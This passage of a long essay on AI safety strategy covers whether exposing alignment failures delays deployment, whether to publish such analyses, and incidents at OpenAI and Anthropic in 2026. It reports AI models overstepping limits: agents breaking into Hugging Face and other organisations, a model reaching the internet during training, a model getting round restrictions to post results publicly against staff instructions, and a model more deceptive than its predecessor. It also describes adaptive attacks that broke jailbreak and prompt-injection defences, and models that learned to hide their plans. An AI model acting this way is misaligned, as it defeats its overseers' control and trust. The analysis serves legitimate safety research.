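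Their analysis is theoretical, and they describe it as highly exploratory. A "yes" doesn't show how likely a failure is, and two methods with the same weakness won't necessarily fail at the same time. They also leave out monitoring, safety tests and the containment of AI systems. By November 2026, OpenAI was depending heavily on such measures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it depends more on monitoring and on sandboxes, restricted environments meant to keep a model from reaching anything outside. If the company continues a training run because of these measures, another paper showing that an alignment method fails may have little effect on the decision, and a paper showing that models can get out of the sandbox would matter more.

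## November 2025 onwards: the argument for making hidden problems visible

A failure can delay a release only if the people in charge understand it and think it matters. On 4 November 2025, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, used this observation to argue that many safety researchers work on the wrong problems. *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers can easily see and understand it, and *illegible* if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot.

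The idea came to him as he tried to work out why he felt bad about the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joining Anthropic to work on alignment. Although he had often said he wanted more philosophers in the field, he decided he really wanted them to work on problems that leaders couldn't yet see.

His reasoning has six steps:

1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or let others deploy it, while a safety problem they understand appears unsolved.
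2. Solving such a problem therefore brings deployment forward.
3. Problems that leaders don't understand won't hold up deployment. Researchers and funders tend to miss these problems too, so few people work on them.
4. Some of the hidden problems could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, and earlier deployment leaves less time to solve them.
5. For anyone trying to prevent such a disaster, solving a highly legible problem is therefore worth little, and may do more harm than good.
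6. Making a hidden problem legible gives leaders a new reason to wait, which is almost as good as solving it.

Suppose, for example, that leaders understand that a new model gives advice on weapons and deletes users' files. They will deploy it once researchers have solved both problems. Researchers solve the weapons problem in year 3 and the file problem in year 5, so leaders deploy the model in year 5. But the model also manipulates its users in subtle ways, which leaders don't know about and researchers won't solve until year 8.

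| Change to the schedule | Deployment | How long the hidden problem stays open afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Year 5 | 3 years |
| Researchers solve the weapons problem a year sooner | Year 5 | 3 years |
| Researchers solve the file problem a year sooner | Year 4 | 4 years |
| Leaders come to understand the manipulation problem | Year 8 | No time |

Solving the weapons problem sooner does not bring deployment forward, because leaders are still waiting for a solution to the file problem. Wei Dai's warning therefore applies only to the last legible problem blocking deployment, and researchers may not know which one that is.

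One commenter objected that a problem is "at grave risk of being solved" once it becomes legible, and by Wei Dai's logic, solving it would speed up deployment again. In the example, leaders deploy as soon as researchers solve the manipulation problem, but this is three years later than they otherwise would have, and with that problem solved.

### Which problems are hidden

When readers asked for examples, Wei Dai said the most legible problems were those that hold up releases. At most AI companies, these include a model that says it wants to cause human extinction or helps terrorists build biological weapons on request. He suggested "wokeness" for Elon Musk's xAI. A problem can evidently hold up a release because a company's owner dislikes it, whether or not it is dangerous.

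He was reluctant to give examples of illegible problems, since most readers would fail to understand them or dismiss them. Five days later he relented and published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list drawn from his own writing. Among other things, he worries that:

- people who gain enormous power through AI may be corrupted by it
- AI systems may manipulate people, intentionally or not
- AI that is bad at philosophy may lead people into catastrophic moral mistakes
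- very capable AI systems may coordinate so well that wealth and power become concentrated.

An AI system that did exactly what its developer intended could still give that developer dangerous power. An analysis of how RLHF fails can't reveal this problem, because the method hasn't failed. Such an analysis could only give people more time to notice the problem in some other way.

The list also gives a reason to think a short pause may be worth surprisingly little compared with a long one. Wei Dai thinks AI could go wrong in many separate ways. Suppose there are five independent problems, each with a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody solves it. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 3%. Solving the first problem raises it to about 6%, and solving the last raises it from 50% to 100%. On this view, a failure analysis that delays a release by three weeks would be a small achievement,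 even if nobody disputed that it caused the delay.

A sceptical reader of the list thought that problems might be hidden because they don't matter. If people have discussed a problem for years and nobody can explain how it would lead to catastrophe, it may be "terminally illegible". The reader suggested recording how long researchers had spent looking for an explanation, so that others could tell when to give up. This seems sensible, since the lack of an explanation is only weak evidence that a problem doesn't matter if hardly anyone has looked for one.

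### When to stop working on a problem

Wei Dai added in the comments on *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* that work on a problem can quickly turn from helpful to harmful. Solving a problem that leaders are unaware of makes AI safer without bringing deployment forward, but once somebody has made the problem legible to them, solving it removes a reason to wait, and other hidden problems may remain. He wants researchers and organisations to change direction at that point rather than carry on out of habit.

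That point is hard to identify because legibility comes in degrees. Wei Dai acknowledged this in the essay and said he had simplified it to make the argument easier to follow. A commenter pointed out that when people only partly understand a problem, trying to solve it is probably a good way to help them understand the rest. Legibility also varies with the audience. Anthropic's researchers have known since 2024 that a planted backdoor can survive safety training, but a legislator may never have heard of one. A researcher who stopped working on backdoors because Anthropic understood them might be stopping far too early.

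Other commenters said safety researchers already choose problems in roughly this way. One cited a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In the talk, Shlegeris imagines a company that is about to deploy an extremely powerful system and is handling alignment as intelligently as it can, then asks what technical research he could do now to improve its plan. The commenter took this to mean looking for problems that companies don't yet see but will see by the time they need a solution.

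If so, the two camps agree on the principle but disagree about which problems are hidden. Wei Dai thinks most ordinary alignment work addresses problems that leaders can already see, and expects them to keep missing the philosophical ones. Many researchers who work on current models think executives don't understand even the ordinary problems, but will as AI becomes more capable. They would rather have solutions ready by then than spend time persuading people.

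Wei Dai replied that stating the principle openly was still useful, since nobody can persuade others to follow a rule that is only an intuition. He gave the example of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superhuman AI. He thought MIRI focuses too much on one danger, that a misaligned AI will seize power, so the public would see no remaining reason to hold back if somebody announced a breakthrough in alignment.

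### How failure analysis reopens a problem

Wei Dai defines a problem as open if it "appear[s] unsolved according to the information" available to leaders. He doesn't discuss failure analysis as such, but his definition implies a role for it. A flawed alignment method can make an unsolved problem look solved to leaders, and an analysis of the flaw can show them that it is still unsolved. One commenter described his own research in much the same way. He tries to work out how companies will attempt alignment and how the attempt will probably go wrong, then explains this clearly enough for them to avoid the mistake.

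Reopening a problem delays deployment only if the repair finishes after everything else the leaders are waiting for. In the invented schedule, suppose a failure analysis shows in year 3 that the solution to the weapons problem doesn't work. If the repair takes one year, the model still comes out in year 5, but if it takes three years, deployment moves to year 6.

An analysis can reopen a problem only if it overcomes whatever kept the problem hidden. Another commenter suggested four reasons people miss problems. The problem may affect only future systems, it may take a long chain of reasoning to understand, people may be making a false assumption about existing systems, or the truth may be emotionally or politically inconvenient. The first three suggest what a researcher needs to show.

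The bank's chatbot, for example, reveals balances when somebody asks in computer code. A board member who believes safety training solved the privacy problem can understand a transcript in which a stranger obtains a customer's balance, without having to follow an argument about how models generalise.

The researcher also needs to show the cause, because the board wrongly assumes that the chatbot learned a general rule about privacy. If the training covered only plain English, the same gap may exist for requests in Polish or in a photograph.

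The board might still decide that the flaw affects only the old product. To influence the next training run, the researcher has to show that the successor will have the same flaw, for instance because the company plans to reuse the training data. It would also help to show that the flaw would be more serious in a new chatbot that can move money as well as report balances.

Researchers can do much less about inconvenience. If the board has promised investors a new model by spring, explaining a problem more clearly may only make its members more uncomfortable. A commenter on the essay doubted that problems need to be obscure for people to miss them, arguing that the right incentives can make people "amazing at not noticing" obvious ones.

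Failure analyses can also show that a whole approach is in trouble. One commenter noted that if researchers keep finding ways round the defences against jailbreaks, the accumulated results could support a more cautious policy. Jailbreaks are already a highly legible problem, so by Wei Dai's argument solving them would bring deployment forward. Repeatedly showing that they remain unsolved instead delays deployment.

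An exchange with the commenter Will Petillo led Wei Dai to think that explaining hidden problems one at a time may be less effective than getting leaders to realise that they are probably missing important ones, and that a list of solved problems is therefore a poor basis for a decision. Failure analysis can also help leaders realise this, because a company that has repeatedly had to reopen problems it thought it had solved has good reason to expect more surprises.

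### Other explanations of the harm

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, wrote the first reply to the essay. He worried that the methods people use to solve legible problems often make the hidden ones worse, and gave RLHF as his main example. He was not very worried that progress on legible problems would make people overconfident. An earlier essay, *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem*, argued that RLHF both advances AI and covers up misalignment.

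Wentworth was suspicious of any argument that people shouldn't do something good because others will respond badly. He instinctively looked for a way to fix the bad response. Wei Dai answered that people make the same kind of argument against capability research, which also does harm only if somebody deploys the dangerous system or fails to secure it. Wentworth thought capability research was different because it directly builds the dangerous thing. Wei Dai then raised the case of a theoretical advance that would help others build more capable AI but wouldn't involve building anything.

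On Wei Dai's account, a failure analysis helps by making leaders wait, whereas on Wentworth's it could help even if the next model came out on schedule, as long as the developer stopped using a method that hid the problem. OpenAI's finding that penalising a model's written plans could teach it to hide them fits Wentworth's account well. If developers stop penalising those plans in response, the finding will have made AI safer without slowing development.

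A summary in the discussion, written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, is unreliable as further support for the argument because Gemini invented some of the comments it describes. It attributes a warning about "making AI seem safer" without making it safe to Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, but he made no such comment. Gemini also invented contributions from the researchers Rohin Shah and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the person who posted the summary did so to show how badly it had hallucinated. The warning itself is reasonable, and Guest and colleagues had made it two years earlier as the false sense of security problem.

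In Wei Dai's terms, Christiano defended RLHF by arguing that researchers sometimes have to solve a legible problem before they can tackle a less legible one, such as aligning systems whose work people can't check. Wei Dai doubted that existing research on the harder problem was promising, and would ask Christiano whether working on some even less legible problem would be safer and more valuable.

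Another commenter thought the best time to work on extinction risks was probably when they had just become legible. Researchers can then study a problem experimentally, for instance by deliberately training models to show it. Wei Dai had compared legible and illegible problems assuming they were equally easy to make progress on, but the legible ones are usually easier. The commenter admitted that legible problems also attract more researchers, so one more person adds less.

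### Problems that companies would solve anyway

The argument came up again in 2026, in the discussion of Ngo's critical history of alignment research. The commenter Raemon pointed out that AI companies already have a motive to solve legible problems. If safety researchers solve them sooner, the next stage of AI also arrives sooner, so the researchers gain no extra time to use the solutions. In Raemon's view, companies would eventually have run into something like the Hugging Face break-in, and politicians and executives would have started to pay attention. The important question was how many years people had spent by then on the harder and less profitable problems.

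Another commenter in that discussion explained that a company can't sell a model that behaves destructively without facing lawsuits, arrests or regulation, and that without sales it will struggle to pay for the next model. Aligning the current model is therefore one of the main obstacles to building its successor.

This version of the argument holds even if leaders don't care about safety, as long as they want products that people will buy. But it covers fewer problems, because customers will complain about a coding assistant that deletes their files but not about a backdoor that nobody has triggered. A failure analysis of the assistant's file handling would probably save the company some time, while one that exposed the backdoor could give it a problem that customers would never have raised.

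Raemon's point about time also assumes that a late solution would be as good as an early one, which may not be true. A company that first faces a problem during a crisis may settle for the quickest patch, while researchers who started years earlier might have found the cause. Safety researchers could then help even if they gained no time, by having a better solution ready when the company needed one.

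### Testing whether leaders would wait

The argument depends on its first premise, that leaders tend to wait while a problem they understand remains open. One commenter on *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* called this "the halt assumption" and doubted it, because many alignment problems were plainly unsolved and powerful people still weren't moving to stop AI development. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI.

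Others gave different reasons for doubt. One expected competition to push companies into deploying a system even if somebody had clearly shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe. Another thought an inadequate model specification, the document describing how an AI should behave, was extremely unlikely to make Anthropic slow down. If so, Carlsmith could improve the specification without bringing deployment forward. A reader of *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* argued that convincing a company's leader wouldn't be enough, because investors would push a leader who slowed down to speed up again, or rivals would overtake the company. Wei Dai agreed that markets were a problem, and thought governments would have to override them through regulation or international agreements.

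He also answered doubts about the halt assumption, that leaders will wait until legible problems are solved. Doubters can replace "legible" with "actually likely to gate deployment" (hold it up). Solving those problems still brings deployment forward, so that part of his argument holds. But the change weakens his case for making hidden problems legible. Explaining a problem to leaders makes it legible by definition, but doesn't ensure that they will wait for a solution. A researcher would also have to make them care about it.

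How much leaders wait also determines whether solving a legible problem is harmful. Let h be the chance that they would wait for a solution. If they wait, an early solution brings deployment forward and does some harm, H, by leaving less time for hidden problems. If they wouldn't have waited, it prevents some harm, B, from a system that they would have released with the problem unsolved. On average, the early solution is worth

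(1 − h)B − hH

This is positive when h is below B/(B + H). If the two harms are equal, solving the problem is worthwhile when the chance that leaders wait is below 50%. If the harm from lost time is three times as large, the threshold falls to 25%. Someone who thinks leaders almost never wait should therefore want researchers to solve legible problems as fast as possible, which is the opposite of Wei Dai's advice.

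The Pentagon contract is weak evidence about h. The government was buying from xAI, not deciding whether to release a dangerous model, and an offensive chatbot is much less serious than a catastrophe. One commenter noted that present systems may not be dangerous enough for their release to be alarming. Leaders who accept minor known flaws today might still stop if they knew of a serious one.

A better test would be a case where a profitable model has a serious flaw that customers wouldn't notice. A delay over a flaw that would have driven customers away shows only that the company wanted to sell a working product. Suppose dated documents show that the company's leaders understood the hidden flaw and what it could lead to. If they held the model back until they had good evidence of a solution, while a rival kept selling, that would support the premise, and releasing it anyway would count against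 it.

The documents have to predate the decision, because otherwise a defender of the premise could always say that leaders who released a flawed model hadn't really understood the flaw. The leaders' standard for calling a problem solved also matters, because they can satisfy the premise by accepting weak evidence. If a company waits three months for a reassuring test but would have accepted almost any result, the delay doesn't make it much safer.

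Whether developers slow down probably also depends on whom the problem would harm. In the discussion of *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, one commenter argued that the people building AI don't want it to be aligned with everyone's interests, because a system that refused to put people out of work wouldn't sell. Another replied that the heads of the leading companies don't want to lose control of AI, since they would suffer with everyone else. Both could be right, because leaders may wait for a solution to a problem that threatens them personally but go ahead despite one that mainly threatens other people. We may therefore learn little about how they would respond to the second kind of problem from evidence about the first.

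Finally, the premise concerns only deployment. A company that refused to release a flawed model but kept training it would satisfy the premise, though its caution might come too late.

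## 2018 to 2026: whether to publish failure analyses, and in what form

A researcher who finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell. Publishing the details informs company leaders and regulators, who can't act on a flaw they don't know about, but it also informs attackers and rival companies. In 2018, security researchers published attacks on other people's defences along with the code, while MIRI, which was then working on the theory of alignment, decided to keep most of its results private.

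### Breaking defences in public

The security researchers studied *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly so that an AI system gets them wrong. An image classifier may label a photograph of a cat as a lorry after small changes to its pixels, even though the photograph looks the same to a person. To find these changes, attackers usually calculate a gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's error. They change the pixels in the direction that increases the error, then repeat this many times.

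Researchers had proposed many defences that seemed to stop these attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, all claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier. Seven made the gradient useless or misleading, for instance by adding randomness, so the usual search no longer found the adversarial examples, although they still existed. Athalye and colleagues estimated the gradient in other ways and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

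One defence kept 32.8% accuracy against the best attack its inventors tried. They had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues carried one out and reduced the accuracy to zero. Another team combined a new way of encoding images with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues cut this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved alone, so adding the encoding had made the classifier easier to fool.

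Athalye and colleagues released their code so that anyone could check the results. They advised inventors to say exactly what kind of attacker a defence should withstand, and to test the defence with an *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of how it works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) expanded such advice into a checklist. The checklist follows Kerckhoffs' principle, the old security rule that a system should stay secure even when attackers know how it works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if attackers can't extract it and the defender can easily replace it.

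The checklist also explains why ordinary testing isn't enough. If a system fails in one case in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure. Someone who deliberately looks for it may find it much sooner.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 recent defences they attacked. The inventors had often tested their defence with an attack designed for another defence, without adapting it to their own.

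Other researchers set up *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard that runs the same attacks on every defence and flags results that may be too optimistic. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits the testing guidelines with greatly reducing the number of poor defences that gain attention.

The habit didn't carry over well to language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that most people proposing defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection did not test them against strong adaptive attacks, and says this was worse than in image classification a decade earlier. The researchers fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences. Some teams did use adaptive attacks on their own defences, including the team behind *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which tested its defences for Google's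 model this way.

So publication changed how researchers tested their work, at least in one field for a few years. This is weaker evidence that publication affects scaling, because the analyses targeted defences from academic papers rather than a company's stated grounds for training or releasing a model.

### Keeping results private

In November 2018, MIRI announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the organisation unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

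MIRI was developing basic concepts for thinking about alignment, and it couldn't tell in advance whether these would also help people build stronger AI. It gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the possible error in a calculation, which makes the answer more trustworthy but doesn't make computers faster. Probability theory can't recognise a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI would want everybody to have its ideas if they turned out to be like interval arithmetic, but publishing them might do harm many years later if they were more like probability theory.

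The policy also had a psychological purpose. MIRI's researchers reported that they held back from some ideas because they hadn't yet considered whether those ideas were safe to share. They could think more freely at closed retreats, where they knew nothing would get out.

MIRI expected secrecy to substantially hurt its recruitment, fundraising and feedback from outsiders. It also recognised that other people would have less time to build on anything it released late. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought the policy would at least show the field what happens when an organisation does this. OpenAI predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its own publishing too. By 2024 MIRI was moving towards policy and outreach, and a commenter on its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy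 Update* welcomed the change. Secrecy is harder to combine with that work because outreach depends on explaining one's reasons.

Similar arguments came up in 2023 over interpretability. Nate Soares, who had announced MIRI's policy as its executive director, wrote *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He still supported the research, but wanted researchers to stop publishing once their understanding could significantly advance AI capabilities. They could then share their findings within a network of people from different organisations who had promised not to use them to build stronger systems. He guessed that the field hadn't reached this point, and thought it far more important to keep direct research on capabilities private.

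That April, the forum post *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* recommended judging each project separately. If work had a high potential to advance capabilities, researchers would first show it to a few trusted people. They would publish the rest widely. Neel Nanda and Stephen Casper, who contributed opinions to the post, thought the choice of project mattered more. They said that if a result would be too dangerous to publish, the researcher should usually have worked on something else.

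One commenter argued that because far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, publishing anything that helps interpretability grow improves the balance. James Payor saw the same imbalance as a reason not to publish, because he thought AI systems were easier to improve than to understand and the larger group would make more use of any insight. He wanted researchers to keep such work within their own groups, though he had no good solution for people who worked alone.

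Another commenter, 1a3orn, objected that secrecy seems to do little harm only if one expects a single brilliant insight to solve interpretability. He argued that software tools become good because thousands of people use them, complain about them and make small improvements. He would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily.

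These arguments apply only partly to failure analysis, because MIRI and Soares worried about ideas that work too well, and a failure analysis shows that something doesn't work. Google DeepMind's finding that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes didn't give anyone an obvious way to build a stronger model. The worry is more serious when an analysis explains a failure well enough to suggest a better design, as Gao and colleagues did when they measured how larger reward models delay overoptimisation.

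### What publication makes possible

Other researchers can check a published failure. Before submitting their paper, Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the inventors of all 13 defences they had attacked and offered to share code or examples. Twelve teams replied and accepted that the attacks worked, and one didn't respond. Outsiders could then run the attacks themselves. If a researcher tells only the company that makes a product, the only people who can check the finding have a financial interest in the result.

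Checking also protects useful methods from bad criticism. Sam Marks could dispute Google DeepMind's interpretation of its autoencoder experiment because the team had published it. If the team had dropped the work without publishing, people elsewhere might have heard only that the tool was useless.

Publication also warns other developers. Suppose five companies use similar training and one discovers that it teaches models to hide their plans. Without publication, the other four may keep using it until they discover the same problem. Publication also gives regulators evidence they can examine and cite, which they need especially for a system in the dangerous valley.

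If critics keep their evidence private, a weak safety plan can also look stronger than it is. A company might announce that it will use current AI systems to align future ones. Without published criticism, investors and officials could assume that experts agree with the plan, and other companies could copy it. A joint slowdown would then be harder to negotiate because it would seem unnecessary. A commenter in the 2023 discussion of *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* argued that interpretability might settle disputes about how hard alignment is without making alignment easier, which would give governments a better basis for acting.

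### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that publication helps attackers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) say that whether it helps them more than defenders depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether somebody else would discover the weakness anyway. They say that disclosing software flaws often favours defenders, but that AI researchers can't assume the same about their own field.

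In a hypothetical example, attackers would find a flaw on their own in 90 days, the developer would notice the attacks 60 days later, and a repair would take another 30 days.

| What the researcher does | Exposure if a repair takes 30 days | Exposure if nobody can repair the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 90 days | From day 90 |
| Publishes immediately | 30 days | From day 0 |
| Tells the developer and publishes 45 days later | None | From day 45 |

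If a flaw can be repaired, keeping it secret is the worst choice. Secrecy is best when the flaw can't be repaired and the developer can't withdraw the system, as when people have already downloaded the model. But many alignment failures don't involve an attacker. If penalising a model's written reasoning teaches it to conceal its plans, publishing that finding gives criminals little they can use.

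A second worry is that fixing the flaw will help the developer sell the product or justify building the next one, and fast automated repair adds to this worry. Publication changes little if customers would have complained about the flaw anyway. For other flaws, researchers can publish their method and some of their tests but withhold the rest. This makes it harder to pass off a hasty repair as a solution, because the developer can't train on the withheld tests and somebody else can use them to check whether the repair works.

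Publishing a failure also helps rivals, since it saves them the work of discovering it. But they also learn not to rely on the method, and everyone is safer if the least careful company knows about a flaw. A commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* warned that if cautious researchers hold back, the fastest progress may come from teams that share freely and assume that more capable AI will be aligned automatically.

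Critics can also damage their own credibility with a weak or exaggerated result. To avoid this, they can follow Carlini and colleagues' rule of testing a defence against the claim its inventors made. If the inventors claimed only that it withstands small changes to an image, fooling it with a large change may be informative but doesn't refute them. Athalye and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that the inventors of one method they included had presented it as a way to study and detect adversarial examples, and had said it was not intended as a defence. A failure analysis of an alignment method should likewise identify the claim it contradicts, preferably one that a developer has used to justify a decision.

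Repeated warnings may also lose their effect. Once researchers have broken 13 defences out of 13, a fourteenth failure will surprise few readers. But readers who have learned to expect failure can reasonably ask the inventor of the next defence for proof before trusting it. A paper that collects many failures, or a public leaderboard, conveys this better than a separate warning about each one. Leaderboards have limits, because a strong attack usually has to be designed for the particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate this work, and *The Attacker Moves Second* recommends human attackers for language models, which makes regular testing expensive.

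### When models read about misbehaving models

A newer objection is that writing about dangerous AI might help create it. Developers train language models on text from the internet, including science fiction, news and research papers about AI systems that deceive people. A model trained to act as an AI assistant might base its behavior partly on these descriptions.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 500 billion tokens (fragments of text), then on another 50 billion in a final stage. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus about 1% extra synthetic documents, which showed AI systems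 behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

The researchers then asked the models to choose between two actions in various situations. In one situation, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 4,174 questions based on AI safety articles, podcasts and textbooks. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions, which therefore tested whether any effect extended to new scenarios.

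| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary text about AI seemed to make the models worse. Extra stories of bad behaviour had a much smaller effect, which disappeared on the textbook questions. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the 45% and 51% scores are both close to chance. The clearest result is that training on text about AI systems that behave well helped.

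These differences partly survived later training to make the models helpful and safe. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on ordinary text still made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on extra examples of good behaviour. After the later training, the model trained on extra text about misaligned AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later, but they also found that some ways of adding such text did lasting harm.

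The experiment's filter removed ordinary discussion of AI and fictional villains like HAL 9000 along with failure analyses, so the results don't isolate the effect of failure analyses. The filter flagged 9.3% of the main training text, roughly 46 billion tokens. A thousand failure papers of 20,000 tokens each would total 20 million tokens, about 0.04% of the flagged text and 1/250 of the synthetic bad examples in the main training stage. If news reports and online discussion added ten times as much, the total would be about 0.5% of the flagged text. The assumed amounts of papers and discussion are invented, and developers may give research papers extra weight, but one more paper seems very unlikely to change a model's character.

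Developers can also protect their models without asking anybody to stay silent. They can filter out failure papers, and researchers can help by marking documents they don't want in training data. But a model that has never read about AI failures may be less useful for studying them. Adding examples of good AI behavior avoids that problem and worked better than filtering in the experiment. It lowered average scores on general ability tests by at most four percentage points, and most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the examples only in the final stage.

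A developer shouldn't treat good examples as proof of safety, since choosing between two written answers is much easier than behaving well through a long task with real tools. But if this kind of training works, the objection to publishing is even weaker.

### Choosing a form of release

Publishing a failure analysis in full, with the code and an account of how the researchers found the failure, lets the most people check it and learn from it. This suits an academic defence that nobody has put into use. It is riskier when the flaw is in a product, because attackers and the developer learn of the flaw on the same day.

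Telling the developer first reduces that risk. In the invented schedule above, 45 days' notice protected users completely because the repair took only 30. But the public learned of the flaw and its repair together, so no unsolved problem remained that might justify delaying the next model. The release that best protects current users may therefore do the least to slow scaling. A fixed publication date helps, since a developer that hasn't finished the repair by then has to explain what it will do in the meantime.

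Developers also need a channel for receiving reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no disclosure channel. Another 44% had policies that didn't mention AI, and roughly 3% rejected reports about AI problems. Only 17%, mostly companies that provide models, stated clearly which AI problems they would accept reports about. Some of these companies may have changed their policies since September 2025.

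Also in 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed standard forms for reporting AI flaws and rules of conduct for the people who look for them. They wanted companies to accept reports about more than conventional security bugs and to promise legal protection to researchers who act in good faith. They also proposed shared arrangements for passing a report to everyone the flaw affects. Sharing reports is particularly important for alignment methods, because a flaw in a widely used kind of training affects more than one company.

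A researcher can report which method failed and how often, but leave out the steps needed to exploit the failure. This still warns the public, but outsiders can't repeat the experiment, and a developer can more easily dismiss the result. Omitting those steps can also hold back defenders. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that people who designed defences kept testing them badly partly because earlier papers had shown only the final attack and not the process of finding it. One compromise is to give the full details to an independent group that can publicly confirm the result.

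The most restrictive option is to share a finding only with people who work on safeguards. Guest and colleagues suggested this in December 2023 for alignment findings that might also speed up dangerous capabilities. They thought national AI safety institutes might be well placed to pass the information on, and noted that the UK's institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had expressed some intention of doing so. But they warned that restricted sharing would often be inappropriate, because it goes against scientific openness and makes a finding harder to scrutinise and build on.

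The effect of a failure analysis depends largely on who receives it. An industry body can warn several developers at once, but they may all repair the flaw and carry on without the public learning that their earlier assurances were wrong. A government institute has less commercial interest in the outcome, but if it has no power to block a release, it can only try to persuade the developer, and if it has promised secrecy, it cannot make its case in public.

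## 2026: incidents, halted training and a shelved release

At the start of 2026, some researchers thought existing alignment methods were nearly good enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

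Garriga-Alonso was optimistic partly because language models had picked up a fair understanding of human values from human writing, and because each new model was only somewhat better than the last. He thought developers could therefore fail at alignment many times, survive and learn from the failures. If he is right, exposing a failure makes the next model safer without giving anyone much reason to postpone it.

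Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, was more cautious. He told Transformer that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thought that safe AI was possible but that companies wouldn't build it without regulation.

In the same period, Anthropic relaxed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had promised to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), a February rewrite dropped that pledge, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A convincing demonstration that a safeguard didn't work would in principle have been enough to stop Anthropic under the old policy, but the company could now accept the demonstration and carry on because a rival was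 close behind.

### What stopped, and what started again

By the end of September, OpenAI and Anthropic had between them halted or cancelled important work at least five times.

| Stop | What came first | Where the finding came from | What stopped | How long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model, disclosed 20 July | The model kept looking for ways round its restrictions | Limited use inside OpenAI | Use of the model within the company | OpenAI gave no length | Limited access, with new tests and monitoring |
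| OpenAI's training, August | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Astra showed signs of Critical ability in cybersecurity | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | Training resumed, and GPT-6 Astra came out in September |
| Anthropic's training, August | Claude models breached three organisations during badly configured tests | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Tighter limits on internet access |
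| OpenAI's training, 20 September | A model in training reached a chatbot on the internet | OpenAI's monitoring system | Training of the most capable models, and their use inside the company | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October without live internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, late September | The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and overstepped its instructions | OpenAI's alignment tests | The planned release | Cancelled | OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further |

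OpenAI built the long-running model to keep working on a task for a very long time, a useful trait that can also be an alignment problem. OpenAI describes a test in which staff told the model to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model got past its restrictions and posted them on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries credited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

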